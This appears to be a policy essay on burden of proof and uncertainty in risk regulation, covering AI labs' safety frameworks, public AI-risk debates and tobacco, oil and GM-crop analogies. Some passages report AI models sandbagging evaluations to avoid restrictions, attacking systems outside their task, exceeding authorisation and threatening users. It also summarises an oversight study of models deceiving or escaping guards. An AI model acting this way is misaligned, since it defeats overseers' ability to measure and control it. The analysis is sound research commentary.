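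The burden was much larger than in the earlier cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. Not all of this resulted from admitting doubt about Astra, because OpenAI began the two-week pause in response to the Hugging Face attack.

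OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had enough evidence by 1 September to confirm the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts guiding the assessment, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

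OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The evidence for that judgment is weaker than the evidence for the danger. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Other monitoring should catch many of those attempts, but OpenAI gave no figure for the combined chance of failure.

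The company also set traps to see whether Astra would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. By the 3/n rule, 100 tests without an attack would still leave a 95% upper limit of 3% on the attack rate, even if the tests resembled real use. Later in September, The Next Web reported a less reassuring result from separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed simulated attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

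The promise to halt development at the Critical level had little effect of its own, because it applied only once the rating was confirmed, and the new safeguards were ready by then. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, when the safeguards were in place, and confirmed the rating four days later. The "cannot rule out" announcement had more effect, because OpenAI started pausing work as soon as it admitted the doubt.

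### The pressure towards confident answers

These four decisions are the ones in which the companies admitted doubt. A developer that says it *can* rule out a capability avoids the extra requirements, so its evidence for that claim deserves at least as much attention.

OpenAI ruled out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level of AI self-improvement, which means working as well as a good mid-career research engineer. The company relied on two tests. The first used programming tasks from OpenAI's own code, and the second used 20 research problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The new model did about as well as its predecessors on the first test and slightly worse on the second. These results are decent evidence that it was no better than its predecessors, but 20 problems are a small sample of what a research engineer does.

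Anthropic had less evidence to rely on for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released the same month. In the system card, Anthropic said the model had reached the top of most of its automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule out that it could do an entry-level AI researcher's job. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

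People who use a model all day may well judge it better than a test does, but 16 people is a small sample. If Anthropic had drawn them at random from a larger group of colleagues, zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of that group disagreeing. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they could all have been wrong for the same reason. The survey supports a best estimate that the model was below the threshold, but it can't provide a bound.

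The model may also affect the result. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions testing its abilities, for instance in biology or chemistry. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI counts a refusal to answer a biology question as a success, so that refusals don't make a model look less capable. This does not correct for wrong answers the model gives on purpose.

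Anthropic also describes some risks in words. Its February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". This avoids the false precision of a figure such as 0.03%, which nobody could defend. But one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million. The risk could also grow tenfold from one model to the next without the description changing, and no later event could show that the forecast was wrong. A risk threshold such as Russell's one in 100 million is impossible to apply to a risk described only as "very low".

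### The demand for numbers

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviewed the frameworks of five companies and found that none included a way to assign probabilities. Its writers, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, want developers to publish their estimates. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, but the paper gives their own views.

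They want to know the chance that a developer fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, fails to detect one, or cannot protect people against it, and how much risk remains afterwards. If each of these three failures had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. A developer that considers only the dangers it has listed leaves out much of this risk.

They also show how the companies' wording hides doubt by inserting the words they think are missing. Where Anthropic wrote that its basic protections were appropriate for its current models, they insert "we believe". They make a similar addition where Google wrote about models that "pose" severe risks, because Google could only know which models it had assessed as posing them. These small additions distinguish a test result from a fact about the model.

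Collman and colleagues' best example is highly persuasive AI. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any source of substantial risk, but it left such AI out of its commitments because nobody yet understood the danger well enough. They reply that poor understanding of a danger is no reason to think it small.

The developers' own documents answer some of the criticism. Writing about ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said that its tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, and that its confidence intervals can be too narrow when a test has few questions. Anthropic says that the question of which protections to apply is "far from solved". When either company imposes safeguards because it cannot rule out a capability, it is also allowing for what its tests may have missed. Collman and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced in April 2025,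 but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the new one for still not specifying how sure the company has to be.

None of this supplies the missing probabilities. Collman and colleagues argue that a guess is better than no number, because others can criticise it and the company can improve it. They cite NASA's published risk estimates. But NASA's managers also put the shuttle's risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, and Koessler and colleagues have warned that a threshold rewards artificially low estimates. A published range with its reasoning would be useful, but a single number would be much less trustworthy if it decided whether a company could release its product.

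Collman and colleagues also say it is "not a coincidence" that the companies leave out the numbers, because an honest total would make further development look reckless. The companies do have that incentive, but Collman and colleagues offer no internal documents like those from the tobacco companies. A developer might also leave out a probability because it doesn't know how to calculate one.

### When the rule becomes expensive

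Anthropic has weakened several promises as its models approached the point where those promises would apply. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of protection before any model reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for releasing Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having publicly defined the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had also removed a promise to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

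Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic was committed to stopping development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the policy that took effect that day, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones continue and set the pace of development, which could leave the world less safe. It also said that some of the highest levels of protection were very hard for one company to achieve. Its third reason concerned the trigger itself. The company had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, but in biology the results fell in a "zone of ambiguity", and it could not show that the risk was low or that it was high. It had tried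 to learn more from a long laboratory trial, but more capable models were available before such a study could finish.

These reasons are serious, because a unilateral pause does little for public safety if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next month. But Anthropic knew about competitors when it made the promise, which was only worth having if the company kept it even when doing so hurt the company. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models, told *Time* that without a fixed threshold the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A developer can nearly always say that a rival is close behind, so the new condition may rarely allow a pause.

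Seven months later, OpenAI made a decision in the other direction. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it respected such limits.

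This shows that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable product because of its own test results. It is weaker evidence that written triggers work, because OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. An assistant that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI was already under great pressure after the Hugging Face attack. The two companies' decisions also differ in kind. Anthropic gave up a promise about future models, while OpenAI held back one model and could release the next on the same evidence if it thought circumstances had changed.

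### What outside rules now require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about their compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, which makes breaking a promise riskier and so gives developers a reason to promise less. The Midas Project's founder described the law's minimum as adopting a plan of the company's own choice and being honest about it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that ambiguous wording can also protect a company, because it makes a violation hard to establish.

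The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set criteria for deciding whether each large-scale risk is acceptable and explain their choice of criteria. The criteria must include measurable levels based on what a model can do, but estimates of the probability of harm are optional. A signatory may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

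The Code also requires a safety margin. The developer has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, for improvements after testing, and for people getting around the safeguards. It should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Suppose a company would add protections when a model scores 60% on a test, but earlier models turned out to be capable of about 10 points more than their first results suggested. A reasonable margin would then move the trigger to 50% or lower. Checking past assessments in this way is a modest form of backtesting. It doesn't require a catastrophe to have happened, because the company is checking its measurements of ability rather than its forecasts of disaster.

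A developer that must determine that the risk is acceptable before going ahead bears the burden of proof, as it would under a disqualification rule. But the developer still chooses what counts as acceptable. Newman and colleagues recommend safety margins and want governments, academics and the public to help set the thresholds, as they do for food and medicines. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that under established standards, organisations set their criteria during planning, before they analyse the risk. This makes it harder to adjust the criteria to fit a disappointing result, but a company can still do so if it can rewrite its framework between models.

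An Illinois law, SB 315, adds audits. An outside auditor can check fairly easily whether a company ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards those tests called for. It is much harder to judge whether 16 employees are enough to rule out a dangerous capability, and an auditor who checks only compliance with the company's own framework would not have to do so.

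## The public dispute over AI risk

People who argue about AI in public often accuse each other of exploiting uncertainty. Critics of the industry say that it asks for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Others accuse the critics of setting conditions that no developer could meet and citing alarming probabilities with little evidence. Since September 2026, some people have also dismissed developers' warnings as advertising. Each side has an obvious motive to exaggerate, but deliberate exaggeration is much harder to prove.

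### Demands for more evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demands like these can repeat the tobacco pattern, in which an industry facing regulation keeps asking for more research and more agreement before anyone acts. They print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess who said what. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the Lofgren letter, and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against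 action on climate change.

The similarity proves little, because an honest scientist in 1952 might have said the same about cigarettes. The evidence against the tobacco companies was the gap between what they knew and what they told the public. Casper and colleagues have no internal documents showing such a gap in AI.

A better argument against waiting for evidence is that developers hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. A government that waits for evidence may therefore depend on the companies it is thinking of regulating to provide it. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory.

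Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules right away, such as requirements to register large models and report serious incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. A disqualification rule is substantive, since it can keep a model off the market, so their argument supports it much less than the comparison with tobacco might suggest.

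People who want evidence first want different things. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should keep the existing rules until they understood AI's "marginal risks", the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. He said the discussion still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". That was a fair description of much of the debate at the time, but it has been less fair since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

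In an article that year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a more moderate position, calling for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had business ties the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies that AI regulation might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" but did not name them. Readers should have been told about these ties because they gave the five an interest in the outcome, though the five may still have believed what they wrote.

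Some of them went on to do work that counts against the idea that they wanted delay. After the veto, Newsom asked for a study of how California should govern AI. Two of the five took part: Fei-Fei Li helped to lead it and Percy Liang was a senior adviser. Bommasani was a lead writer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any particular bill, but it rejected the idea that governments must wait until a harm has happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that outsiders assess the risks, and it favoured whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harms. Casper and colleagues had asked for much the same measures.

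### What California took from tobacco and oil

Bommasani and colleagues used the history of tobacco to argue that weak early rules can do lasting damage. The first American regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required one line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. The federal rule then overrode stricter efforts by the states. An industry that can't prevent regulation may therefore gain by accepting weak rules early.

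Their energy example adds to the evidence about what oil companies knew. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change. Six months earlier, a Stanford engineer had told the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The booklet's writers may not have heard the briefing, but the institute had been warned through its task force.

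Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco and oil industries that a company's internal research should be open to outside checks. They add that they are not suggesting AI companies share those industries' motives. The evidence does not support a stronger comparison, because a similar opportunity to hide research does not show that AI companies have used it in the same way.

### Who cites evidence to regulators

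American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a regulation. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* to study who supplies evidence about AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations. They dropped 10,452 shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, and then removed copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments.

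A language model extracted the citations. In a sample that the researchers had marked by hand, it found more than 80% of them, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct. Tran and colleagues then sorted the commenters into six types and compared how much they cited in comments of the same length:

| Type of commenter | Citations, relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 |
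| Government bodies | 2.2 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 |
| Businesses | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 |

By these estimates, a business comment of typical length contains about four citations and a university comment nearly ten. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues write that this record conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as "a potential delay tactic". The finding is awkward for any company that demands evidence and supplies little, but it doesn't establish why the company did so. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies each comment supported, so a business that cited nothing may have been asking for stricter rules. Their category covers businesses in general, not only AI developers, and they did not check whether the firms that call for evidence are the ones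 that cite the least. A firm may also leave citations to its trade association. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their citations and cannot tell what effect anyone intended.

The pattern also looks rather different from the tobacco campaign. The cigarette companies paid for research and sent it to doctors and policy makers, whereas businesses commenting on AI sent regulators less research than most other groups. However, when businesses cited research by their own staff, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. This difference deserves a closer look, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

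### A ban until scientists agree

The best-known demand for something like a disqualification rule is the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should end only with a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

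The condition requires agreement among scientists, where other proposals require a numerical bound. But the text does not define "broad" or specify who counts as a scientist or who decides that they agree. Suppose there are 1,000 recognised experts and a consensus means 90% of them. Any 101 could then keep the ban in place by withholding their agreement. If a consensus means 70%, it would take 301. Those who withhold agreement would not have to say what evidence would satisfy them.

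The institute also objects to superintelligence because it could take away people's jobs, freedoms and dignity, and no safety test would resolve those objections. An expert who opposes the technology for such reasons may sincerely believe, each time, that the safety evidence is not quite sufficient.

The condition is still harder to abuse than the American worst-case rule, which one respectable dissenter could be enough to trigger. The history of smoking also suggests that a determined minority can delay a consensus without preventing it, since scientists had agreed on the harm by 1964 despite the cigarette companies' spending. But those scientists could study a growing number of deaths, while nobody can collect data on superintelligence because it does not exist.

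Developers could also try to manufacture a consensus. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or taken money from big technology companies. A vote among these academics would include many people with ties to the industry.

The institute defends the ban by saying that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent. It adds that AI tools could bring great benefits without superintelligence. If so, a ban that lasts too long would sacrifice less than it seems to. Supporters also point to a poll, which a commenter quotes under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). In it, 64% of people thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, while 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The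 poll is decent evidence that the public wants developers to bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't show whether they could ever meet it.

One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement a global ban rather than a temporary pause. No published document shows that any signatory plans to refuse agreement whatever the evidence, though a developer might take the Asia Times description as a sign that the statement's condition is a formality. Two of the signatories, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, have no obvious commercial interest in common.

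### Tegmark's 90%

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. His calculations were like those the physicist Arthur Compton made before the first nuclear test. Tegmark wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the chance of losing control of such a system, and said that it was not enough for them to "feel good about it". He thinks that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules.

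Even the historical figure is uncertain. According to the Guardian, Compton put the odds of the bomb setting off a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. In their own paper, Tegmark and three of his students give a limit of 3 in 100,000, about 90 times higher, and call the story apocryphal.

That paper, Engels, Baek and colleagues' *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), studies a plan in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they do not. The researchers set language models against each other in four games. In each game one side tried to deceive or escape, and the other tried to stop it. Every model received a rating for each role, as chess players do. If a guard's rating is D points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

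1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A guard that is 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11, or 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Finally, they imagined a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next, and so on up to the system that people are worried about. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. When the final system was 400 points more capable than the first supervisor, the best chain would succeed 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in three of the games. In the fourth, a debate in front of a judge, it would succeed 51.7% of the time, but a judge who guessed at random would be right in half the debates.

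Three of the four games thus give a failure rate near 90%. The paper contains no probability for a real superintelligence, however, so the similar number is not enough to show that it is the source of Tegmark's figure. Engels and colleagues say their method could estimate such a probability after further work in more realistic settings. Nobody knows whether the real gap would be 400 points, or whether a popularity score can measure it.

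The result also depends heavily on whether guarding is easier than escaping. Suppose that a guard and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, and that each extra point of ability adds one point of skill. A single guard then succeeds 9% of the time across a 400-point gap, and splitting the gap into two equal steps lowers this to 6% (24% × 24%). If guarding is easier, so that a guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58% of the time (76% × 76%). With an 800-point advantage, two steps succeed 94% of the time. The best available plan therefore fails 91%, 42% or 6% of the time, although the gap in general ability is the same. A company told to calculate its own Compton constant could assume an 800-point advantage as easily as a critic could assume none.

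The results also depend on Engels and colleagues' assumptions that straight-line trends continue beyond the models they tested and that each link in the chain is independent. They instructed the models to act as adversaries, so the results concern how well a hostile system would do, not how likely a system is to be hostile. In the simulated escape, more capable models were hardly any better at escaping, while more capable guards performed better. This would be good news if it continued, but role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The researchers disclose most of these limits. Like Häggström, they point out that the danger returns with each new system. Even if the chance of losing control were only 6% each time, the chance of having kept control throughout would fall below one half after 12 systems.

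Tegmark's 90% is reasonable as a personal judgement, but presenting it as the result of a calculation is false precision, at least on the evidence of this paper. A high figure helps his case because he campaigns against a technology that goes ahead by default, but nothing suggests that he disbelieves it.

### Probabilities without past data

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, think nobody should use such figures in policy. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, they say that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful", because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They also reject the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious enough possible harm justifies restrictions before there is proof, and advise governments not to act on speculative estimates.

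The disagreement among experts supports the view that there is no reliable way to estimate the risk. Engels and colleagues report that the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of losing control of AI close to zero, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10–20%. People with a reliable method and access to the same research should not differ so much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction.

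Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, offers a partial reply. Superintelligence has no track record, but it resembles some things that do, such as the rise of human intelligence or the growth of corporations. The estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the comparisons and how one combines them. The highest figure is about 1,700 times the lowest, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite that spread as support for their view.

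Even a range this wide is enough for some decisions. Spread evenly over the 47 years from 2023 to 2070, the lowest figure is about 1 in 470,000 a year, which is more than 200 times Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. Anyone who accepts both that limit and these comparisons does not need a better estimate. The range does not help someone who would tolerate a 2% risk overall, because it includes values above and below 2%. Freitas Groff also found that most of the comparisons do not support a chance of doom above one half. This counts somewhat against Tegmark's estimate, although he was estimating a different danger.

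Bommasani and colleagues' remark about nuclear weapons suggests another reply, that a good theory can replace past data. This works for bombs because physicists have a well-tested understanding of them, but no theory of how a superintelligence would behave has passed comparable tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also difficult to use in defence of developers. If nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, no developer can defend a bound on it, and a disqualification rule therefore blocks the activity. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid commitments based on speculation, while supporters of the rule conclude that developers should stop. The lack of data doesn't favour either conclusion, so people have to choose by deciding which mistake would be worse. A company that cites the argument against Tegmark's 90% also can't offer a reassuring figure of its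 own.

### Warnings as marketing

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

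According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios does not name anyone who made the accusation.

Hiscott had described a similar suspicion the year before, which she called cynical. By emphasising or even overstating the danger, the leaders of AI companies might present themselves as the only people who can deal with it. Regulators would then rely on them for guidance, which would give the industry more control over its own oversight. A warning that a product could end the world may also impress investors, because it implies that the product is powerful.

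This gives Anthropic a possible motive, and the timing is suggestive. But Axios notes that influential people in AI have said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". So nobody invented the warning for the share sale, though a company could have been using it as a sales pitch for years.

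The behaviour of the two researchers is better evidence of their sincerity. Coxon gave up his job, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan could discourage people who are about to buy its shares. Such warnings also encourage politicians to restrict the industry, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Both men were probably sincere, but that doesn't make a figure of 10% accurate. Axios notes that inside a laboratory such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

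AI companies now face accusations of both exaggerating risks and hiding them, sometimes from the same writer. Hiscott also compares them with tobacco companies and worries that they keep bad results to themselves. Both suspicions could be correct, because a company might hide a failed test while talking freely about a distant catastrophe. But a critic who treats every reassurance as denial and every warning as marketing leaves the company no way to appear honest and learns nothing from what it publishes.

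### Documents and interests

Public documents support parts of two of these accusations. The other two rest on what somebody stands to gain:

| Accusation | Documents | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for evidence are a way to delay regulation | Five authors' undisclosed business ties, and the few citations in business comments | That anyone wanted delay for its own sake |
| The Statement's signatories would never accept that AI is safe | None | That anyone plans to withhold agreement regardless of the evidence |
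| Tegmark's 90% is more exact than his evidence | The oversight paper, which gives no figure for real systems | That he knows the figure is unsupported |
| Laboratory warnings are marketing | None | That anyone at a company exaggerated a warning to sell shares or gain influence |

Unlike some of the tobacco files, none of these documents records what anyone privately believed. The absence of such records is only weak evidence of innocence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer reports a possible design flaw by email, an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as an example of a company losing in court after its staff had written about risks internally. A company that follows this advice will leave few records, whether or not it has anything to hide. Casper and colleagues therefore want the law to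 require developers to write down their risk assessments.

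## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Tobacco is the only one of these cases in which a court found that companies had deliberately deceived the public. People in the other cases had similar reasons to exaggerate, but they worked under different rules and left different evidence behind:

| Case | Default outcome | Who gained from doubt | Who gained from precision | Who held the data | Could outcomes test the claims? | Evidence of bad faith |
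|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Sales continue | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, through low tar figures | Manufacturers and outside scientists | Yes, over decades | Strong: internal documents and a fraud judgment |
| Fossil fuels | Burning continues | Producers | Supporters of emission cuts | Producers and outside scientists | Yes, over decades | Moderate: public statements contradict internal forecasts |
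| Worst-case rule | Project waits for an adequate analysis | Project opponents | Agencies and applicants | Mostly agencies and applicants | Rarely | Weak on both sides |
| Drug petitions | Generic waits for approval | Makers of the original drug | Generic makers | Each company, for its own product | Sometimes, after approval | Moderate overall, weak for most single petitions |
| Reactor study | Licensed plants keep running | Opponents of nuclear power | The industry and its regulator | The regulator and plant operators | Barely, over decades | Weak for the calculations, somewhat stronger for the summary |
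| Bank models | Business continues, with capital held against the risk | Hardly anyone, because unmodelled risk costs capital | Banks | Banks | Yes, within days for trading and years for loans | Moderate overall, stronger at JPMorgan |
| AI developers' own rules | Release goes ahead, with extra safeguards if a danger cannot be excluded | Critics who want more safeguards | Developers | Developers | Partly for abilities, not for catastrophe | Weak |
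| Public dispute over AI | Development continues | Companies that want to postpone regulation | Campaigners with alarming figures | Mostly developers | Not for extinction | Weak on all sides |

The last column partly reflects where investigators have looked. The strongest evidence comes from files that courts and a Senate committee obtained from companies. None of the evidence in the table comes from a campaign group's internal files, so campaigners may look better partly because nobody has searched their records.

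### Who holds the data

When a cigarette company said that nobody had proved its product harmful, readers could reasonably assume that it had investigated, and in fact it had done so and hidden the results. An opponent of a new technology who says that nobody has proved it safe usually has no laboratory results to hide. She can only read what the developer has published and point out what is missing.

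Greenpeace's *GM Farm Scale Trials* (2003) is a typical example. The British government had spent four years comparing how genetically modified (GM) crops and ordinary ones affected farmland wildlife. Shortly before the results came out, Greenpeace listed questions the trials had not addressed, including effects on bees and soil and the contamination of neighbouring crops. Anyone could check the list against the trials' design.

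A developer can also create a gap that outsiders cannot see. In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller describes an industry researcher who fed ladybirds on maize engineered to poison rootworms. Almost all the ladybirds were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, he stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds. Someone who saw only the second experiment would not have known what might happen on the eighth day.

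An opponent's exaggeration is therefore easier to expose, because the developer can publish the missing result. If the developer has the result and withholds it, outsiders should take the doubt more seriously. Opponents without private data can still mislead by selecting published studies as one-sidedly as the propagandist modelled by Weatherall and colleagues. Some opponents do have private data. For example, a drug company that petitions against a generic has years of experience with the original.

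### Who gains from research

Suppose a new crop stays off the market unless field trials clear it, and everyone gives it a 40% chance of passing. The seed company wants the trials because the crop has no chance of approval without them. An opponent who cares only about keeping the crop off the market would rather prevent the trials, even though he thinks the crop will probably fail. If the company could sell the crop until trials showed harm, the company, rather than the opponent, would have nothing to gain from them.

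The British trials were a legal step before a commercial licence, according to GMWatch's *GM trials face delay as crops destroyed*. The same report said attacks on the fields might leave government scientists with too little data to recommend commercial growing. In spring 2000 the government had hoped for up to 80 trial plantings and got 49, of which activists significantly damaged 10, by Greenpeace's count. Earth First! Action Update's *FSTs destroyed* listed six more damaged trials, although a farmer's mistake with herbicide may have caused the worst loss.

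By 2010 a French biologist, Marcel Kuntz, had listed more than 70 attacks on public GM research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. Most of the targets were field tests designed to assess safety, according to *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), published by ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology. That August, 65 activists uprooted experimental vines at Colmar in eastern France. They did so even though a group that included opponents of GM crops had helped to guide the experiment, according to *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond*. In February 2025 vandals near Verona attacked five vine seedlings that researchers had planted to test resistance to downy mildew, according to Seed World.

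Not every attack destroyed the research. Vandals damaged 53 of the 64 plots in a Swiss wheat experiment in 2008, but they removed only the tops of some plants. *Transgene × Environment Interactions in Genetically Modified Wheat* reports that the loss of leaf area was within the natural variation in the field.

Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024) report in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* that France has had no GM field trial since 2013, and that some French researchers and companies have moved theirs to Britain or Argentina. They describe this as a de facto ban, since French law still allows trials but nobody applies to hold one. The attacks may have contributed, but so did years of political hostility to the crops. Kuntz is one of Ricroch's co-authors, so the study is not an independent check on his list. Switzerland now holds its trials on fenced and protected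 sites.

Anyone who destroys a trial to keep a crop blocked manufactures doubt, as the tobacco companies did. We don't know how many of the attackers had this aim. Someone who believes that GM pollen will contaminate a neighbour's field might pull up the plants only to stop the pollen, although the effect on the research is the same.

The British attacks could easily have hurt the opponents' own case. Researchers completed the trials and found that GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the ordinary crops, while GM maize was better. Greenpeace had called the trials a fix, but according to GMWatch's *GM crops worse for environment*, its spokesman Charlie Kronick welcomed the bad results from an experiment "designed to show GM in a good light". An unanswered question blocks a crop only until somebody answers it, whereas a bad result can block it permanently, so opponents who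 are confident they are right have a reason to protect the trials.

### When delay is the whole prize

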